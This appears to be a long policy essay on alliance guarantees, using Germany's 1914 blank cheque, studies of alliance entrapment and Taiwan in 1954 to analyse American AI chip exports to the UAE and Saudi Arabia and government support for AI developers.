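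He also cites as evidence that Vienna had previously abandoned plans against Serbia when Germany was unwilling to help. In his view, Franz Joseph favoured a peaceful solution, and Berchtold leaned towards confrontation but did not seem determined to act alone.

The claim about Franz Joseph is the weakest of these. Before he knew how Germany would respond, he had signed a letter calling for an end to Serbia's role as a political power in the Balkans. The precedent of December 1912 is much stronger. Berchtold had learned then that Germany might not support him, and in July 1914 he asked for its backing before taking the plan to the joint ministers.

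Tisza's opposition is another reason to think a German refusal would have worked. He could block a war, and his colleagues needed a week to win him over even with Germany's support. Without Germany's promise, they could not have warned him that hesitating would lose the monarchy its ally's loyalty, and his proposal for demands that Serbia could meet would have been much harder to dismiss.

Much evidence also suggests that Vienna's determination to fight Serbia did not come from Berlin. Biliński and Andrian-Werburg both said so afterwards. Zagare cites Hew Strachan's count that Conrad had proposed war with Serbia twenty-five times in 1913 alone. In the companion article, Zagare quotes Williamson, who writes that "the steps that pushed Europe toward war were taken in Vienna".

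This evidence shows how much these men wanted a war, but not that they would have fought one without Germany. Conrad's twenty-five proposals all failed. Williamson also gives Berlin an important part, adding that German support ensured a military rather than a diplomatic solution this time. The political scientist Jack Levy has argued that Vienna preferred even a continental war to a negotiated peace, but he meant a war in which Germany fought on Austria-Hungary's side. A German refusal would have made Vienna consider the far worse prospect of facing Russia without Germany.

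A more serious objection is that Vienna might not have believed the refusal. It had annexed Bosnia in 1908 without properly consulting Germany, and Germany backed it anyway. Berchtold could have attacked Serbia in the same way, expecting, as the chain-gang argument implies, that Germany would have to save its only dependable ally if Russia came in. The treaty of 1879, read literally, would have obliged Germany to do so.

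Invading Serbia after a German refusal would have been a much bigger gamble for Austria-Hungary than annexing Bosnia-Herzegovina in 1908, which it had already administered for thirty years. The invasion would have taken weeks to prepare, and in that time Germany could have made its refusal public or repeated it to Russia. Berchtold would also have needed Tisza's consent to a war that both Germany and Russia opposed.

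The leadership in Vienna had changed since 1912. Jack Levy and William Mulligan stress that the murder of Franz Ferdinand removed a voice for peace from it. Richard Ned Lebow, whose argument Zagare discusses, also thinks the murder silenced the strongest advocate of peace there and inflamed opinion in both capitals. If the archduke had helped prevent war in earlier crises, those crises are a less reliable guide to what a German refusal alone could have achieved in July 1914. But his death also left fewer people in Vienna who could stop Berchtold, which made Berlin's answer more important.

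An outright refusal on 5 July would therefore probably have prevented an attack on Serbia that summer, but perhaps not a later one. Zagare himself argues that another crisis could have produced the same combination of Austro-Hungarian determination and German support, as had happened before. A postponement would have done little to reassure German leaders who expected Russia to be much stronger by 1917. They would also have had an ally that felt betrayed, the outcome Bethmann feared most.

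A conditional promise might have avoided much of this harm. If Germany had promised to protect Austria-Hungary against Russia only if Vienna first made demands that Serbia could reasonably accept, it would in effect have taken Tisza's side in the council of 7 July. Berchtold would have had German protection for a diplomatic success but not for the war he wanted. He might have complained that such a success was worthless, as most of the ministers did anyway, but he would have struggled to tell them that Germany had abandoned the monarchy.

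## How often allies drag in their guarantors, and what restrains them

A conditional promise would have been normal. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson (2012) counted 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to their members. In 139 of them, slightly more than half, the allies had to fight only if an outsider started the conflict. In another 46 they had no automatic duty to fight, and only 74 included a promise to defend the ally no matter what. Germany therefore went further in July 1914 than most guarantors do in writing. It is harder to establish how often such promises drag guarantors into war.

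### How rare entrapment is

The political scientist Tongfi Kim argued in a 2011 article, *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States*, that entrapment is rare. Entanglement is any case in which an alliance draws a state into a conflict it would otherwise avoid. Kim counts it as entrapment only when the ally's own hawkish behaviour drags the state in. By this definition even July 1914 is a doubtful case, since Germany had spent three weeks urging Vienna to act.

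Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, looked for entanglement involving the United States, which has had more than sixty formal allies since the Second World War. According to Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, Beckley examined all 188 militarized disputes involving the country between 1948 and 2010. He found some evidence of entanglement in 18 of them, just under 10 per cent. The 18 disputes belonged to five conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

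Beckley doubts even these five cases. In each, he found that American leaders had other important reasons for getting involved, that they carefully limited their support, or that one member of the alliance restrained another. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States restrained an ally or broke a commitment. He blames American overreach mostly on the country's own leaders, who exaggerated threats and underestimated the costs of war.

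Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021), in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, reviewed the research for the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute. They report that scholars have identified no war in which the United States fought for an ally emboldened by the American commitment. But they think entanglement contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and in two crises in the Taiwan Strait. This list overlaps with Beckley's only in Vietnam and the Taiwan Strait. Libya came after the period Beckley studied, but the other differences suggest that the count depends heavily on how researchers judge leaders' motives.

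### Why a low count may mislead

Lind thinks Beckley defined entanglement too narrowly. Beckley looked for conflicts in which an alliance dragged the United States in against its national interest. But leaders may come to see the credibility of their alliances as a vital interest in itself, and then his definition excludes a war fought for that credibility.

Lind's main example is Korea, which Beckley did not count as entanglement. In 1950 American officials worried that failing to resist the North Korean invasion would weaken their alliances in Western Europe. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, also stressed South Korea's importance to the security of Japan. Lind suspects that Beckley would have found more such evidence if he had examined the other 170 disputes as closely as the 18.

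American officials said they had to fight in Vietnam to keep the confidence of Japan and NATO, but the NATO allies did not want them to intervene. Beckley calls this self-entrapment, while Lind replies that it is one way alliances entangle states. Beckley's distinction is useful for the problem of the blank cheque because it shows that a guarantor can suffer badly from worrying about its reputation even without a reckless ally. Neither Japan nor the European allies had chosen the risk in Vietnam.

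A more serious problem with the low counts is that guarantors may rarely suffer entrapment because they fear it and write limits into their promises. If so, the low counts don't show that a promise without those limits would be safe.

Beckley largely accepts this explanation and uses it to defend alliances. He argues that American leaders managed the risk by inserting loopholes, avoiding costly commitments, keeping many allies with different demands, and using explicit commitments to restrain allies as well as deter enemies. Priebe and colleagues agree that the United States knowingly allied with states that might entrap it and tried to reduce the danger with conditional terms.

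Lind points out that Beckley's data cannot properly test his explanation. A war that an American ally fought without the United States would support the explanation, but it would not appear in a list of American disputes. Beckley acknowledges this. His count is therefore reasonable evidence that a careful guarantor can protect itself, but almost no evidence about unlimited guarantees.

Most of the disputes Beckley studied also date from the Cold War, when the United States depended much less on any single ally than Germany did in 1914. Lind quotes a warning from David Edelstein and Joshua Itzkowitz Shifrinson that people who infer from the Cold War that entrapment is unlikely today may be "right on the history but wrong on the implication".

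### Allies with and without conditions

If limits on alliance promises explain why entrapment is rare, allies promised unconditional support should behave more aggressively than allies promised conditional support. An earlier study by Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds found no such effect, but it put all defensive alliances into one category. *Ally provocateur* (Benson, Bentley and Ray 2013) separated the conditional alliances from the unconditional ones.

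They concentrated on revisionist states, which want to change the existing order, for example by taking disputed territory. A satisfied state has little reason to start a conflict, however much support it has. They found that revisionist states with unconditional promises of support were more likely than those with conditional promises or none to start a militarized dispute with a country their alliance was aimed at.

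*Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (Leeds, 2003) similarly found that promises to defend a possible victim made disputes less likely, while promises to support a possible attacker, or by outside powers to stay out, made them more likely. In July 1914, Vienna hoped that Germany would support it and Russia would stay out.

These are correlations, and states do not receive alliances at random. Benson and colleagues explain that states tend to make unconditional promises when they think a partner needs the freedom to behave provocatively. Some of these partners may already have been planning a conflict, as Vienna was when Hoyos left for Berlin.

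Data based on treaty texts may also miss the most dangerous promises. A researcher would presumably classify the Dual Alliance as conditional, because the blank cheque was never part of the treaty. Austria-Hungary could then count as evidence that conditions do not restrain allies, even though it started a war after Germany had promised it unconditional support.

### When a generous promise keeps the peace

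The best case for a generous guarantee is that a guarantor can sometimes gain by making its ally more willing to fight, as *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) argues.

Their model has a challenger and two states it might threaten. Before any crisis, the two states agree how much aid each will give the other in a war. The challenger then either threatens one of them or does nothing. A threatened state either gives way or fights, and only that state knows how much a war would harm it.

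Suppose everything it has at stake is worth 1. It loses *x* if it gives way. If it fights, it loses everything with probability *p* and also bears a cost *c*, but receives aid *y*. It is therefore better off fighting when

*c* < *x* − *p* + *y*

Every increase in *y* makes it willing to fight at a higher cost to itself, which is the moral hazard in the model.

An example with invented numbers and stakes of 100 illustrates the benefit. The challenger demands 50 and has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. Without aid, the threatened state fights only if its own cost of war is below 10. If that cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, it fights one time in ten. A war would bring the challenger 40 on average but cost it 50, a net loss of 10. Making the threat is still worth 44 to the challenger on average, because the other side gives way nine times out of ten.

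Now the ally promises aid worth 90. The threatened state will fight whatever its cost of fighting, so the challenger would lose 10 by making a threat and does not make one. War is avoided, and the ally never has to provide the aid. The paper calls this gain from avoiding a conflict a "deterrence surplus".

If war costs the challenger only 30, however, it gains 10 from fighting and will make its threat even against a state certain to resist. The aid then deters nobody, and every threat leads to war, whereas previously nine in ten ended with the threatened state giving way. In the basic model, two states that both face such a challenger would not form an alliance. They might still form one if the aid improved their chances of victory enough to outweigh its cost.

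Only the challenger can start a crisis in this model, so Benson and colleagues do not consider an ally that uses its guarantee to attack another state. Austria-Hungary was the challenger in its quarrel with Serbia. German support made war look more attractive to Vienna, and Serbian resolve, however firm, was unlikely to deter the Austrians.

Germany's promise fits the model better as protection against Russia. It could have persuaded Russia that Austria-Hungary would not give way under threat. But the model assumes that the challenger knows about the aid, and Berlin kept its promise secret for most of July. Deterrence also required Russia to prefer abandoning Serbia to fighting, as Jagow wrongly expected it would. A generous guarantee is much safer when the ally wants only to keep what it has and the opponent knows of the promise and does not want a war.

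### Taiwan in 1954

The United States faced a similar problem in 1954, and Benson uses its solution as his example of deliberate vagueness. Mao Zedong, China's Communist leader, declared that Taiwan should be "liberated" and began shelling Quemoy, an island just off the mainland. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who had lost the Chinese civil war and governed Taiwan, held the island. President Eisenhower wanted to deter an invasion of Taiwan without letting Chiang pull him into a war with China.

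In a treaty signed that year, the United States promised to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, as well as "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". This left unclear whether it would defend Quemoy and the other offshore islands. The two sides often skirmished over these islands, and American officials would have struggled to tell who had started a fight. A firm promise to defend them would have made it easy for Chiang to provoke a fight.

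Eisenhower also sent different messages to the two sides. In secret notes exchanged with the Nationalists, his government reserved the right to decide whether to help them, which gave Chiang reason to doubt American support. Mao still had reason to fear it, because Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, boasted that they would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons against Communist China.

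Germany did almost the reverse in July 1914. It promised to back whatever Vienna decided about Serbia, while Eisenhower's firm commitment covered only territory that Chiang could not easily use to start a war. Benson notes that the United States did not worry that Chiang would find another protector, so it was free to disappoint him.

A vague promise may also fail to deter. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of deterrence, wrote in 1960 that visible loopholes weaken a threat, citing the treatment of Quemoy as an example. Many historians similarly blame Sir Edward Grey for leaving both alliances unsure in July 1914 whether Britain would fight. Eisenhower avoided a war with China, but only after a crisis in which his government threatened to use nuclear weapons. Beckley counts that crisis among his five possible entanglements.

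According to Benson, an unconditional promise creates less moral hazard if the guarantor and its ally want the same settlement of the dispute. If they want different ones, the guarantor should add conditions or stay vague, especially if it is powerful, because the ally then expects to gain more from its help. He is sceptical of promising only a limited amount of aid, since a strong guarantor that has joined a war will want to win it. Germany and Austria-Hungary had not agreed on a settlement, and Germany was by far the stronger, so his theory would have favoured a conditional or vague promise in 1914.

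### Holding an ally back once a crisis has begun

A guarantor that has already made its promise has to rely on pressure to restrain its ally. Jeremy Pressman's *Warring Friends* (2008) examines attempts by allies to stop one another from using force, many of them American attempts to restrain Israel. The United States failed to prevent Israel from attacking Egypt in 1967 or invading Lebanon in 1982. It succeeded in October 1973, when Israel decided not to strike first although it expected an attack, and again in 1991, when Israel stayed out of the Gulf War while Iraq fired missiles at its cities.

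Pressman argues that a stronger ally can restrain its partner only if it is willing to use its power. It is more likely to succeed if its leaders are united, treat the matter as a priority and can offer the partner another way to reach its goal. In 1991, for example, the United States gave Israel an alternative to attacking Iraq by sending it air-defence missiles and hunting for the Iraqi launchers itself. On 30 July 1914, Germany's leaders were divided, were not treating restraint as a priority and had no alternative to offer Austria-Hungary.

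Military and economic aid also has a mixed record of restraining allies, according to Priebe and colleagues. Dafna Rand, a former American official now at the Brookings Institution, examined the wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Yemen and Afghanistan in *Why can't the United States end allies' wars?* (2026). She interviewed more than thirty senior American officials and used hundreds of government documents, according to The Debrief's *New Report Reveals Why the U.S. Can’t End Its Allies’ Wars*.

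She concludes that the United States has the most influence in the first weeks of a war and loses it as the fighting continues. In all four cases, the allies shared broad aims at the start but had not worked out what political result they wanted. Early success then led some partners to ask for more, just as rising costs made Washington keener to negotiate. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Biden administration offered Israel firm support while advising restraint. Rand thinks Israeli leaders mostly heard the reassurance, much as Berchtold did when he read Bethmann's warnings.

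Rand chose wars that the United States found hard to end, so she cannot show how often restraint succeeds. She interviewed American officials, who may find it easier to blame a partner than their own government, though she also describes American failings, including mixed signals from different agencies. Her cases are more useful for understanding how influence declines than for estimating how often a guarantor is dragged into the fighting.

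Junior allies can also restrain their guarantors. Earlier in 2026, Britain at first refused to let American forces use Diego Garcia, a joint base in the Indian Ocean, for strikes on Iran, and Spain closed its airspace to American fighters and refuelling aircraft (Council on Foreign Relations, *Fighting Without Friends*, 2026). Allies have some power over a guarantor's wars when it needs their territory. Austria-Hungary had similar power over Germany, which needed the Austro-Hungarian army in Galicia.

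### What restraint costs in trust

Each of these tools supplies one or more of the six terms that Germany left out of its promise. Rand's proposal comes closest to including all six. She wants the United States and its partner to sign a "security contract" early in a war, stating their shared aims, the result they want and their standards of humanitarian conduct, with regular reviews of strategy. Nobody seems to have measured how much each tool reduces trust, but the cases give some idea.

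| Tool | Terms it supplies | Likely cost in the ally's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to fight only if an outsider attacks | Defined trigger | Low, though the ally may fear a quarrel over who attacked first |
| Deliberately vague promise | Way to withdraw | High, since the ally cannot count on help even if it behaves well |
| Private notes reserving the decision to help | Way to withdraw, and in practice a veto over the ally's plans | High, but the ally knows where it stands |
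| Security contract | Agreed aims and a duty to inform; reviews can serve as deadlines | Low before the fighting, higher once the ally is winning |
| Threat to withhold arms or money | Way to withdraw, and in practice a veto | High, especially if the threat is public |
| Help in reaching the goal another way | Ally's consent to a veto | Low, but the guarantor has to pay for the help |

How much mistrust a guarantor can risk depends partly on whether its ally could find another protector. Kim's *The Supply Side of Security* treats alliances as contracts in a market shaped by how many countries can supply protection. On this view, Germany could have risked annoying Vienna with conditions in early July 1914, since no other country was likely to protect Austria-Hungary against Russia.

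## Great powers and allied states with advanced AI

In 2026 great powers also support their allies by supplying them with advanced AI. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, because American companies design the best AI chips and American officials decide who may buy them. Supplying an ally with AI does not in itself commit a great power to help if that ally gets into trouble. But the ally can use the technology in ways that make enemies for its supplier, and a supplier that has invested heavily in an ally may find it hard to refuse help.

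Neither the officials who made these deals nor the analysts who have commented on them have compared them to the blank cheque. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, told *The Economist* in 2023 that relations between the United States and China resembled those before the First World War, but he was discussing their rivalry rather than guarantees to smaller allies.

### Chips, data centres and frontier models

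A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Developers train it by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's, and need similar chips to run it once it is trained. A data centre houses thousands of these chips and supplies them with power and cooling. The industry measures large data centres by the electricity they use, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The trained model is a set of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

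The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which foreign buyers need a licence for advanced chips. American officials now often write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. For example, the department's International Trade Administration calls its gateway for these exports the *National SI Center* (2026).

### The exports programme and Pax Silica

Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) invited proposals for 90 days from 1 April. Successful groups may get faster licence reviews, better access to federal credit and help from American diplomats. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, a group normally meets the programme's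 test of American content if at least 51 per cent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. Chinese-owned companies cannot take part.

By 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department had chosen the first 33 packages and was due to open applications for specific foreign deals on 30 November (Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026)). Approval helps a company to sell but does not promise any ally a particular number of chips.

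Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals, energy and computing power. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) became its ninth signatory in January 2026, as Varghese reported in *Major move*. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including the UAE, Qatar, Israel, Japan and Singapore, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting these supply chains, but Saudi Arabia did not. The signatories also planned five working groups, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

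The next day, the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The department cited a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass the chips on (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Israel also signed in San Francisco, but the same rule prevents chip designers based in Israel from qualifying as "authorized", unlike those in America's closest partners (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Membership of Pax Silica evidently does not guarantee free access to American chips.

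### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has received more American support for AI than any other Gulf state. The two countries agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed G42, the UAE's main AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants*, 2025).

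In July 2026 the department replaced case-by-case licensing for approved recipients in the UAE with a standing permission, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026). G42 and its cloud company Core42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence, as can eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, for their projects in the UAE. The permission also covers UAE government agencies, expressly including the armed forces.

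The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule does not define an American company, and EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that the requirement baffled export control experts. It might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* cited people familiar with the talks as saying that G42 planned to become mostly American-owned. June Park, a political economist, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its present status than to restructure the company (EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls*, 2026).

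The largest project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that G42, OpenAI and Oracle are developing in Abu Dhabi. It is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus.

### Saudi Arabia

Humain still relies on a licence, which the United States can revoke for a specific product or user. In October 2026, Humain agreed with Nvidia to develop up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity with about 27,000 chips. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), deliveries of about 6,000 chips were to start before the end of the year. The other 21,000 would follow from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. Humain set aside 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, possibly the cloud company Nebius, which EnterpriseAM's *Humain finds its anchor* lists as a customer for up to 50 megawatts.

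These figures are small compared with Humain's target of about three gigawatts by 2030. The war with Iran has also made the plans less certain. In October the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, attacked Riyadh's airport and killed at least 13 people, and the government postponed its main investment conference.

### What China offers

China's arrangements are harder to compare because it has published nothing as detailed as the American rule for the UAE. The Chinese company Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023 and has tried to sell AI chips to the UAE (ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*, 2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so other countries can use them without an agreement with Beijing. This gives China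 some influence, but China has little control over what an ally does with a downloaded model.

### The six terms in the Gulf agreements

The American arrangements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia contain some of the six useful terms that Germany left out of its promise to Austria-Hungary in July 1914.

| Term | UAE, under the July 2026 rule | Saudi Arabia, under Humain's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | A sale to an approved recipient | A sale to Humain, up to 35,000 chips under the 2025 approval |
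| Agreed aims | General cooperation, with no list of permitted AI projects | Not public |
| Deadline | 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42, none for the government | Not public |
| Veto | Over who receives chips and over some uses | Over particular products and users |
| Duty to inform | Little in the rule itself | Reports to the Commerce Department |
| Way to withdraw | The Commerce Department can change the rule without public consultation | The Commerce Department can revoke the licence |

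The UAE has the more generous arrangement but also the clearer deadline, which applies only to its two companies. The Emirati armed forces can keep receiving chips indefinitely without a licence. The department's stated purpose was to help the UAE's defence establishment support American interests in the Middle East. General American restrictions on dangerous uses still apply, but the UAE does not have to consult Washington before using the chips in, say, a cyberattack on Iran.

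The November rule partly fills the information gap. Exporters must now find out who uses a foreign data centre, and they need a licence if the data centre gives companies based in China or other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Johnson describes the rule as restricting data centres located in embargoed countries, but Holland & Knight and the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) both explain that it covers data centres anywhere.

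American officials have written careful terms about where advanced AI chips go and who may use them, but much less about what an approved ally may do with them. In July 1914, Germany similarly left Vienna to decide what to do with German support.

### Supplying technology and promising to defend it

The July rule permits the UAE to buy chips, but it contains no promise to protect the country's data centres or to support it if its AI projects cause a conflict. The department describes the UAE as a Major Defense Partner, but this status concerns military cooperation and arms sales. In San Francisco, the members of Pax Silica agreed to cooperate in protecting technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". This wording fits theft and foreign ownership better than armed attack.

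The United States has promised to defend some Pax Silica members. Its treaties with Japan and South Korea, for example, cover armed attacks on their territory, which would presumably include an attack on a data centre there. Its promise to Qatar specifically mentions infrastructure. In October 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, under which the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security, and would respond with military force if necessary. A large data centre could count as critical infrastructure, although the order does not mention AI and a president can revoke it.

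Saudi Arabia was discussing a similar promise with the United States in November 2025, according to a Ukrainian news report, *США дозволили експорт сучасних американських напівпровідників компаніям із Саудівської Аравії та ОАЕ*. The report is weak evidence that the talks took place, and it does not show how they ended. Saudi Arabia is now a Major Non-NATO Ally, a status that does not oblige the United States to defend it.

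Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly promised to defend an ally's AI project regardless of what the ally does with it. A secret promise is possible, since the blank cheque was also secret for most of July 1914.

The war with Iran shows that attacks on data centres are a real danger. In March 2026 strikes hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and in September the company said it could not restore access to data held only in one of the damaged zones. The attacks also show that the stronger partner can bring danger to the weaker one. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it provided intelligence to the American military. The attacks do not show whether the United States would go to war to protect a data centre, because it was already fighting Iran.

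### How an ally could endanger its supplier

American officials most often discuss the risk of diversion, in which a buyer passes chips to a rival or lets the rival use them over the internet. Johnson cites reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have gone to China. Models can also leak. Jesse Marks, a consultant, points out that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it, so an American developer that trains a model abroad has to trust its host. The November rule also formally abolished an export control on model weights that the government had never enforced.

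Diversion and theft would strengthen a rival, whereas an ally's use of AI for cyber operations could draw the supplier into a war over the ally's interests. If Emirati forces used American chips and models to disable an Iranian port, Iran might hold the United States responsible even if nobody in Washington had known of the plan. An ally could also deploy a powerful model without adequate safeguards and accidentally cause damage in other countries, which would then have to judge whether it was deliberate.

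An ally's AI project could also frighten a rival before anyone had used it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state that seemed close to dominating the others through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, physically attack the data centres. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and suggests that it could keep the peace if every side understood the threat.

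They are mainly concerned with rivalry between great powers. The position is more complicated if the project belongs to an ally.

### A hypothetical threat to an ally's data centre

Suppose an ally has built a data centre with 100,000 of its guarantor's chips and has secretly started to train a model there. A rival power discovers the project and believes the model could soon break into its military networks. It threatens to destroy the site's power supply unless the ally stops within ten days. The ally asks the guarantor for help.

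If the guarantor promises to retaliate for any attack, the ally has little reason to stop its AI project. The rival must then accept the project or risk war with the guarantor, much as Russia had to choose between abandoning Serbia and fighting Germany. The guarantor would also risk war for a project it had not approved and might not understand. Flatly refusing to make that promise is safer in the short run, but the rival might conclude that threats work, and other allies might start looking for a new protector.

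The guarantor would probably do better to make a conditional promise, as Germany could have done with Vienna. It could offer to defend the data centre if the ally paused its training and let the guarantor's inspectors examine the model. It could then tell the rival enough to calm its fears. Such a deal would be hard to arrange in ten days, because the ally would have to reveal its secrets and the rival would have to believe the inspectors.

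The guarantor could create moral hazard, encouraging the ally to be reckless, even without promising to fight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ally would gain 20 by finishing its project, but there is a 40 per cent chance that sabotage stops it and the ally loses 50. The ally's expected gain is 12 and its expected loss is 20, so it gives up. If the guarantor promises to replace any destroyed chips, the ally might lose only 20 from sabotage. Its expected loss falls to 8, so it carries on. The guarantor now has an expected bill of 12 for a project it may not have wanted.

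The guarantor may also find it hard to stay out of an ally's conflict. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in Stargate UAE, so an attack on a site like that would destroy American property and might kill American staff. The American government would face strong pressure to respond, whether or not it had promised to.

The example assumes that the rival can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. The rival might easily confuse them, since both use the same chips and buildings. Judging by Iran's reason for the strike in Bahrain, a rival already at war may not care about the difference.

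### Generous backing or conditions

The main argument for backing an ally generously is that it might otherwise turn to another supplier. William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, said in March that American leadership in AI depended on being able to export it to allies. The exports programme accordingly favours proposals for countries choosing between American and Chinese technology. If such a country bought Chinese systems, the United States would lose the sale and have no say in how the country used them.

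This is more worrying the more the other supplier can offer. EnterpriseAM reported in October that no rival yet matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training models, and that buyers of AMD or Qualcomm chips needed the same American approval. A Gulf state that wanted to train a frontier model would therefore have had no good alternative in late 2026. One that only wanted to run existing models could more easily have managed without the United States. Washington has considerable room to set conditions as a result, but it will have less if Chinese chips improve.

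Winter-Levy and Tawil also support conditions. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), they want the government to treat the programme as economic statecraft, rather than use it to approve deals that companies would make anyway. A government that supports such deals gets nothing in return from the buyer.

The UAE got its new status partly by helping the United States in a war against Iran, in which it carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. After the war began, its officials asked the White House for better access to chips. American officials told reporters that the UAE had shown itself to be a reliable ally, and the Commerce Department's July rule supports this account by mentioning the UAE's part in the American campaign. Rewarding an ally for its loyalty is reasonable, but other governments may conclude that joining a war is a good way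 to obtain chips. A supplier that wants cautious allies would do better to reward them for keeping to its terms.

The United States may also find its conditions hard to enforce. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion there, and the American bases on its territory have become more important since the war began. An Emirati investment company bought 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business for $500 million. Democrats have asked whether this influenced the chip approvals, and the White House denies any conflict of interest. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the large American cloud companies. An American president might therefore hesitate to threaten the UAE, as Bethmann hesitated to threaten Vienna.

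### Control through supply

The comparison with 1914 fails most clearly in how the stronger partner can withdraw its support. A supplier can deliver chips in stages, as Nvidia plans to do for Humain, and stop after any stage. It can also withhold repairs, software updates and access to new models. Germany could not have supported Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia in stages while waiting to see how Vienna behaved. Once Russia attacked, Germany had to fight or break its word.

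An AI supplier can punish a minor breach with a minor penalty, which makes its threats more believable because it does not have to risk the whole alliance. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre operator that starts providing restricted computing power to Chinese companies may need new American permission even for chips it installed earlier. The Commerce Department can also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

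But withholding supplies works slowly. Chips keep running for years after delivery, and an ally in the middle of a training run may not need new ones for months. American permission is a legal requirement, and withdrawing it would not switch off the chips, so an ally willing to break the rules could continue for some time. In the hypothetical ten-day crisis, threatening to end future deliveries might persuade the ally's leaders to stop but could not force them to. Control through supply is most useful before a crisis, while the ally still needs the next shipment and has not yet started anything that a rival might want to destroy.

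## Governments and the AI developers they protect

Governments also support the companies that build advanced AI. A company that depends on a government for protection, money, chips, energy or legal shelter is a client developer, roughly like a junior ally. It decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it, but taxpayers, other companies or people abroad may suffer much of the harm if something goes wrong.

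Government support encourages an AI developer to take risks when it reduces the developer's own losses, or makes it less likely that anyone will stop the developer, without giving the government a say in what the developer does. This support can take the form of money, an expected rescue, legal protection, pressure on foreign regulators, or a declaration that the government will not slow the industry down. Most support does not have this effect. A research grant, for example, helps a developer build a model but leaves the company just as exposed if the model does damage.

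### Money and expected rescues

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company hoped for a federal "backstop" for the loans it would use to buy chips. Lenders would charge less because the government would cover their losses if OpenAI could not repay them. Within hours, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her use of the word had confused her point. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place.

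Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, although it planned to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. But he thought that if someone used AI for a cyberattack that disabled critical infrastructure, only the government could deal with harm on that scale, which would make it the insurer of last resort. He did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies.

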